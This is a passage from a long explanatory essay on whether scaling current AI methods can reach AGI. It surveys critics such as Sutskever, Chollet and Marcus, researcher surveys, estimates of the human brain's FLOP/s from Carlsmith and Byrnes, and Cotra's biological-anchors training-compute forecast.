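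Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Training on human text first makes those successes likely, while Silver's approach has to get them some other way. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward. A pre-trained model might get the answer right once in four attempts. AlphaZero could start from nothing because random play sometimes wins board games. Silver and Sutton have a good case that a machine needs experience to go beyond human knowledge, but their case that it should start without that knowledge is much weaker.

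### Ilya Sutskever: poor generalisation

Sutskever has described a fault in present systems but has not published a remedy. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he argued that these systems generalise much worse than people. He gave the example of a model that may do extremely well on programming tests, yet introduces a second bug into a program while fixing the first. When the user points this out, the model fixes the second bug and brings back the first.

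He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while another student does well after only 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train models like the first, and choose the practice tasks partly to raise scores on well-known tests.

Sutskever divides the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because they knew a larger model trained on more data would be better. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He expects the next large gains to come from trying new ideas, and founded the company Safe Superintelligence to look for them.

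Sutskever's view predicts that models will keep doing better on tests than at useful work. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee fits this, but it also fits Amodei's view that reinforcement learning has so far covered too narrow a range of tasks. Developers could tell the two explanations apart by steadily widening the range of practice tasks and testing models on kinds of work they had never practised. Amodei would be right if the gap between models' performance on practised and unpractised work closed, and Sutskever would have the better explanation if it stayed the same size.

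### François Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet turned a similar complaint into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence if the system had enormous amounts of practice or if its designers built in the answer. In simplified form, he measures intelligence on a task as:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

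and then averages over many tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Their totals below the line are 20 and 1,000, so on this task the first program is 50 times as intelligent.

Chollet thinks scaling up training data misses the point because it increases both a system's skill and the experience against which that skill is measured. A system can therefore become far more capable without becoming more intelligent in his sense.

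With the paper, he published the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised facts give little advantage.

Chollet proposes that a system write a short new program for each unfamiliar problem, with a neural network to guide the search. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are 10 billion five-step programs to try. If the network narrows each step to three plausible operations, only 243 remain. The network supplies something like intuition, and the search checks whether a program reproduces the examples. He co-founded Ndea in 2025 to develop this approach.

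Chollet predicted, largely correctly, that larger pre-trained models would remain poor at unfamiliar puzzles until systems could work out new solutions while answering. The first big jump in performance came in December 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which Chollet called a breakthrough. But o3 and its successors reasoned in ordinary text and did not need the explicit program search he had in mind. Astra's later success on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games makes it even harder to argue that present methods cannot handle new tasks.

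Chollet can still object that an AI's intelligence should be judged relative to all the training it had before the test. How much this should count against AI depends on how one counts the knowledge that evolution gave people. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher formerly at DeepMind, suspects that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". For example, a person's built-in talent for recognising faces would be little help in predicting how a protein folds.

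### Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao: symbolic structure

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that apply to anything put into them. He gave a simple demonstration in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A small network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, such as 0110 and 1010. Given 1111, the network answers 1110, whereas a person would answer 1111.

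The cause is the way the network learns. Each digit has its own input unit, and training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit is never active and its connections never change. The last output unit learns to give 0 every time. Training on more even numbers would not help. A rule such as "output = x" would work immediately for every number.

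Modern networks partly avoid this problem. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the text, so if it learns to copy a token in one place, it can often do so in another. Developers also train on data broad enough that it usually includes the equivalent of odd numbers. Marcus's example shows that scale can't fix every gap in what a network learns, but not which gaps remain in much larger networks with a different design.

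In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) pointed to continuing errors as evidence that such gaps mattered. xAI had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but he reported that Grok 3 invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He accepted that longer reasoning would help for a while, but expected the benefits to be concentrated in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of data they know to be correct. Progress in those fields has since been far greater than his article suggested. His doubt about other fields is close to the main technical doubt that Amodei, on the other side of the debate, admits to.

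Many researchers who share Marcus's concern want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky describes a version favoured by Francesca Rossi of IBM, in which a language model suggests an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. Proof-checking software already does this in mathematics, and many AI systems write and run ordinary programs for calculations. Marcus argued in 2025 that such tools had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. If a network that calls on a separate program counts as neurosymbolic, then current methods already include his proposal, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the model itself must also contain symbols.

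Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, wants machines that can invent new concepts, and he thinks computing power and a single learning algorithm are not enough to build them. He compares a language model to a dense net whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never disappear. In his account, a human mind keeps a graph of linked concepts and can add new ones, such as "number" or "entropy", while a trained model can only recombine what its fixed parameters already contain. His company, Unreasonable Labs, pairs language models with a symbolic structure that can change after training.

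The company says that in an early demonstration, its system designed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought its designs looked similar, though neither of them is an expert. Scientists have also published papers on such structures for decades, so the demonstration gives little reason to think the symbolic part was necessary.

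Cao's prediction that language models alone will never have a truly new idea is hard to test, because people can describe almost any discovery afterwards as a combination of older ideas. Kahn reports a more usable standard from Demis Hassabis, who thinks AI would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own and considers this much harder than proving other people's.

### Surveys of researchers

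In the most widely quoted survey on scaling, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey as a whole had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

The 76% may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. People at the companies that train the largest models, who know the most about unreleased results, were probably a small minority. The question also doesn't define "current approaches". AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing,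 so some respondents may have taken the term to mean only larger pre-training runs.

Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun. The result supports his doubt about scaling but not his remedy, since the question did not cover what else AGI would need. Another part of the survey suggests many respondents would have agreed with Marcus instead. Among those who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

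No later survey appears to have repeated the question about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. These answers don't show whether the experts think scaling is enough.

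The experts in the same survey may have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

A more recent judgement comes from the 12-member panel of Stanford University's five-yearly study of AI. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel concluded in November that scaling had produced the main advances since 2021 but was running short of good new data and becoming too expensive. It expects further progress to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Two of its members, Michael Wooldridge and Peter Norvig, also contributed to the AAAI report, so the two reports are not fully independent. The panel's forecast is also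 compatible with a broad version of the scaling claim, because present methods already include more time to reason.

### How long a missing idea would take to find

Hassabis's estimate falls between the two camps. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he put the odds that such breakthroughs are needed at only about even, and said existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation". He has access to unpublished work at a leading laboratory, so his estimate, though uncertain, is more informative than most outsiders' confident predictions. He also sets a demanding standard for AGI, which he says should match every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest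 scientists and artists.

Whether such ideas would refute the scaling claim depends partly on what people call them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that some changes to the current approach will be necessary for human-level AGI, but it classes anything a large community is already working on as an "evolution" of that approach. It includes world models in this category, whereas LeCun calls them the next AI revolution.

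Even a revolution might not take long. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common version, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least another t years is T ÷ (T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important advance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of one within three years, and the same formula gives a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years.

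The calculation uses no information about the problem. It also assumes that the next great advance will be the one AGI needs, although the next several could be useful for something else. But it shows a gap in the argument that AGI must be far away because language models can't get there. According to the post, the transformer had to wait for large computers, but a new method would not, because companies have already built them.

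Critics could answer that the delay will be long because the missing idea is unlike anything researchers are now trying, and that AI systems might not shorten it much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a strong form of the sceptical view, in which present architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would, so people would have to find the missing idea themselves. Cao's argument about new concepts, if correct, would support this view.

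## How many operations per second the human brain performs

Even if researchers found a missing idea, they would still need computers fast enough to run it, and the brain is the only working example they can use to judge the speed required. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task a person can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number. Neuroscientists don't agree on an answer, and he warned that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

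### Counting the signals between neurons

One way to estimate the brain's operations per second is to model its machinery in just enough detail to reproduce what it does. A neuron's chemistry is complicated, but it affects the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals the neuron sends. Carlsmith therefore estimated the computation needed to reproduce these signals and ignored whatever else happens inside the cell.

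The main signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike can release a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. If that voltage gets high enough, the next neuron fires a spike of its own. The cost of modelling the synapses is:

number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

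The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.

The spike rate is harder to measure. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates of the brain's computing power used an average of about that rate. But in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second for the cortex. Estimates from recordings are often higher, partly because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 spike a second.

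The simplest model needs one FLOP per spike, to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. A more realistic model would include how a spike's effect rises and fades, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated would take 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover this and other complications.

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
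|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| One possible middle | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. Better counts of synapses and spikes could narrow this range by a factor of 100, but the remaining factor of 100 comes from not knowing how much of the brain's detail matters.

The formula leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but this computation could still be substantial because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, even when no spike arrives. Modeling each neuron as a very simple unit of the kind used in artificial networks, updated 100 times a second, would take 10¹³ FLOP/s across the brain. A more realistic model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond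 for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith suspected that this last model was more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, because nobody knows how the brain learns. In artificial networks, the usual learning procedure takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Some changes in the brain are also too rare to require much computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that receive signals appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith guessed that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning too. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels,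 the pores that let charged particles into a cell. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

The brain has other kinds of signals, but they probably add little to the total. Neurons release some slow chemical messengers rarely, perhaps only one packet per 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to process some information, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

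The estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could be too low because it counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

The estimate could also be far too high. Suppose someone applied the same method to a V100 chip without understanding how it worked. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real speed. The brain might likewise use many parts to do something fairly simple. For instance, about ten variables can describe most of the activity in some local networks of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall, though the chip is only a rough guide to the brain because engineers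 planned every part of it, while the brain evolved.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec's calculation from the retina uses the second method, which starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how retinal cells respond to natural images. Scaled up to a whole retina, these networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether we compare neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. That gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

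Moravec's figure was probably too low, because besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where moving objects will be and adjusts to changes in light. But the newer figures may be too high, since the networks are trained to predict the cells' exact responses, which could take much more computation than doing the retina's job. An efficient image classifier can sort ten photographs a second into 1,000 categories using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lower retina figure. The retina's first stage of processing probably doesn't need a thousand times as much.

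Carlsmith also used that classifier to make an estimate from the visual cortex:

1. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the classifier needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed.
2. Human vision is more reliable on unusual images, so assume that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
3. Assume that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and devotes 1% of its capacity to this task. The task then uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain.
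4. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Other reasonable-looking assumptions gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith called his inputs "very made-up", and the second and third steps are little more than guesses. There may be no correct percentage, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because the visual cortex doesn't keep image recognition separate from its other work. In mice, the same neurons respond to images and to the animal's own movements.

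### Limits from energy

The third method looks for an upper limit in physics. According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The brain is at about 310 kelvins, so erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

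Carlsmith needed two more assumptions to turn this into FLOP/s. The first is that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit. An ordinary computer does this when it replaces two numbers with their sum, since nobody can recover the original numbers from the sum. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. If both are right, a computer would need at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain.

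Neither assumption is a law of physics. A computer can in principle avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run every calculation backwards. But such a machine would have to waste almost no energy, and the brain doesn't appear to work that way. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Several of the experts therefore thought the true requirement was far below the limit. The method can help rule out extremely high estimates, but it isn't evidence that the answer is near 7 × 10²¹.

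### Limits from communication

Engineers balance computing speed with communication speed because a processor that computes faster than data can reach it sits idle. If evolution struck roughly the same balance, the speed at which the brain moves information is some evidence of how much it computes.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a test in which supercomputers follow the connections in a huge random network. It counts each spike crossing a synapse as following one connection, and estimates that the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. The eight supercomputers it examined could perform about 500 to 600 FLOP for each connection they followed. At the same ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

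The answer changes if the comparison uses a different machine or a different feature. The computer scientist Paul Christiano estimated very roughly that a V100 chip moves data ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. That would suggest the brain performs no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But if each synapse stores one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this method little weight.

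| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling mechanisms | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up a part | Newer networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up a part | Visual cortex and image classifiers | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | Cost of erasing a bit | No more than 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Supercomputers' ratio of computing to communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

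Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are his judgements, not averages of the results. He relied most on the first method, whose range is centred on 10¹⁵ on a logarithmic scale.

### Why some estimates are much higher

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, or copy its workings in software. AI Impacts lists their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. Simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Including the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would raise this to 10²², and including the cell's chemistry to 10²⁵.

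These figures are estimates of something different from Carlsmith's, because a copy made without understanding the brain has to include any detail that might matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's method also updates the simulated parts at every small time step, rather than only when a spike arrives.

A newer estimate suggests that a simple emulation might need less computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that emulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the requirement rises in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need a little over 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is about a tenth of Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure and close to the top of the range obtained by counting signals.

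The best evidence for a very high number comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues' study of a single neuron, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, one of the large cells that send signals out of the cortex. They gave the model random inputs at its synapses, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the nearest millisecond.

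A network needed seven layers of 128 channels each to do this accurately. The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, which make the effect of an input depend on the voltage nearby. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that the branches of a real neuron can combine signals in complicated ways before the cell fires.

Carlsmith estimated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of activity. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The second figure is two million times his best guess for the brain.

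The larger number may be too high. It is based on every neuron needing as many operations as a large pyramidal neuron, but about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny cells with few synapses. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would give about 3 × 10²⁰. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a smaller network might work, so their result is an upper limit on how complex the neuron's behaviour is. The brain also may not depend on the exact timing of every spike.

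The most important objection is that something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. A supercomputer may struggle to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's work. To help settle this, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a real neuron on a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one neuron could learn this, simple neuron models would clearly be leaving out something useful. Christiano was very sceptical that it could.

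### The case for a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run an AGI at human speed. His standard for AGI was the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he assumed people had already spent a few years making the program efficient.

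Byrnes began with the same formula but chose lower inputs. He thought 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second were better guesses, and that one FLOP per spike was probably enough, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. He argued that a program written for a computer chip could achieve the same result with perhaps a hundredth of the work, because it wouldn't have to imitate neurons. He therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the graphics card he had in mind, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

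In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate its hardware perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a computer running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, less exact imitations played the same games well at 25 megahertz. The example shows that unnecessary accuracy can require far more computing power, but the programmers knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody knows this about the brain, and Byrnes did not justify choosing a factor of 100 rather than 2 or 10,000.

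Byrnes was equally optimistic about memory. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge a large language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities, and that this knowledge could fit into 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give about the same total. With at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would store only about a thousandth of a bit in each. Byrnes suggested that a brain needs many synapses for each fact because synapses also do calculations.

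In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit from 10 gigabytes to about 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his overall conclusion, but the change weakens it because his original argument assumed 16 gigabytes of memory, which could not hold 100. The graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but all 100 gigabytes only ten times. In response to such concerns, Byrnes said that people probably use only a small part of what they know at any moment, which is why a friend can jog their memory.

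Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because of memory. He objected that compressing the brain's knowledge so tightly might greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes listed this kind of mistake about memory among the most likely reasons he might be wrong. He thought an even more likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and need much more computing power to make up for it.

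### Why the brain has no single speed in FLOP/s

Better measurements would narrow these ranges but would not produce one correct number, because the brain does not work in FLOP and any estimate depends on what the computer must do. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a computer one FLOP, so a person who needs five minutes to do it multiplies at about 0.003 FLOP/s. But reproducing the activity of all the neurons the person used in those five minutes might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or far more.

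Carlsmith separates several questions that people tend to combine. One is how little computation could match a person's performance by any method. Another is how much a machine would need if it had to work somewhat as the brain does, which depends on how close the resemblance must be. A third is how much would be needed by programs that engineers could realistically find, which might be much less efficient than the best possible one. He estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, which doesn't conflict with Byrnes's lower figure or with a much higher one for emulation.

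FLOP/s also leaves out memory. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every step. Carlsmith's estimates assume the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

### Comparison with a running AI model

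A language model's speed in FLOP/s is easier to estimate, because producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a useful example because its developer published the necessary figures. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, the calculation is:

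2 × 32 billion × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This estimate is about a three-hundredth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a third of the lowest figure from counting signals in the brain. It leaves out some of the computation used to look back over earlier text, which can become significant in long conversations. Companies don't usually publish the sizes of the strongest closed models, but even a model with ten times as many active parameters would need only 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the same speed.

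The comparison shows that a computer can write software and answer difficult questions while running far below most estimates of the brain's speed, so those tasks don't require 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But it can't show whether the brain estimates are too high or the model lacks some of the brain's abilities. A person's brain also controls a body, interprets constant sights and sounds, and keeps learning while it works. Someone who agrees with Byrnes could take the model's low number as a sign that intelligence requires little computation. A critic of language models could reply that the remaining abilities are the ones that require a lot.

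The model's FLOP/s also depend on how the operator runs it. At 500 tokens a second instead of 50, it would use ten times as many FLOP/s but give the same answers sooner. About 300 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would together use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but no single copy would be more capable.

At 50 tokens a second, Kimi K2 would use only about 3% of a V100's arithmetic speed. But if each parameter takes up one byte, the whole model needs a terabyte of memory, as much as about 33 V100s have. Serving one user at that speed would also mean reading 32 gigabytes of parameters for every token, or 1.6 terabytes a second, while a V100 can read only about one terabyte a second. Operators reduce the amount of data read per token by processing many users' requests together, so that the chips can use each parameter several times after reading it once.

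## How well the brain's computing power has predicted AI progress

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as fast as the brain became cheap. But a computer of that speed would take 32 years to match the computing a brain does by age 32. Developers want to finish training in months, and nobody knows whether one lifetime's worth of computing would be enough. A better forecast requires estimating how many FLOP training will take in total and when somebody will be able to pay for them.

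Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra took several quantities from biology and used each to guess how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI is defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition depends on an AI's effects, a system might meet several definitions of AGI some years before it counted as transformative.

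### The six anchors

Four of Cotra's six anchors use the same formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, also in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has made the model better or worse. H might be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning to run a company. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, each one horizon long. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

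Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the figure Carlsmith had also settled on, and multiplied it by ten because artificial networks would probably be less efficient. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in large networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, and roughly 10¹⁴ examples, training would take:

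10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

She considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three versions of this anchor.

| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
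| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. These figures come from Cotra's own text. Some summaries differ, including one by Epoch AI that gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

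The genome anchor assumes that researchers could search among compact genomes, as evolution did, instead of all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model would have 750 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network. She calculated that the same approach would produce a mouse-sized model for about $2 million, but nobody had built one.

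For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time and 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a discussion of the report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

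An error in the brain estimate affects this forecast twice, because a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters and so needs more examples. If the brain estimate rises tenfold, the training requirement rises about 63-fold. Counting signals between neurons gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. With that ten-thousandfold range in the formula, the training requirement varies by a factor of about 16 million.

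### A human lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the simplest, and it starts from one multiplication:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the year of Cotra's report. Training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a third of a lifetime. By May 2022, Google's PaLM had exceeded one lifetime, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

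AI capabilities did not jump when developers passed the estimate of the brain's computing power. PaLM was a gradual improvement on earlier language models and was still far from matching people across the range of cognitive tasks. Today's much stronger systems came after developers used hundreds of times more compute and added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

The simple comparison fails even after allowing for uncertainty about the brain's speed. Speeds of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s correspond to lifetimes of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took more than any of these. Only much higher estimates of the brain's speed would put a lifetime's computation above Grok 4's. One such estimate, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, treats every neuron as a seven-layer network and implies a lifetime of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

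Computing on this scale has become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could do over 200 human lifetimes' worth of brain computation in that time.

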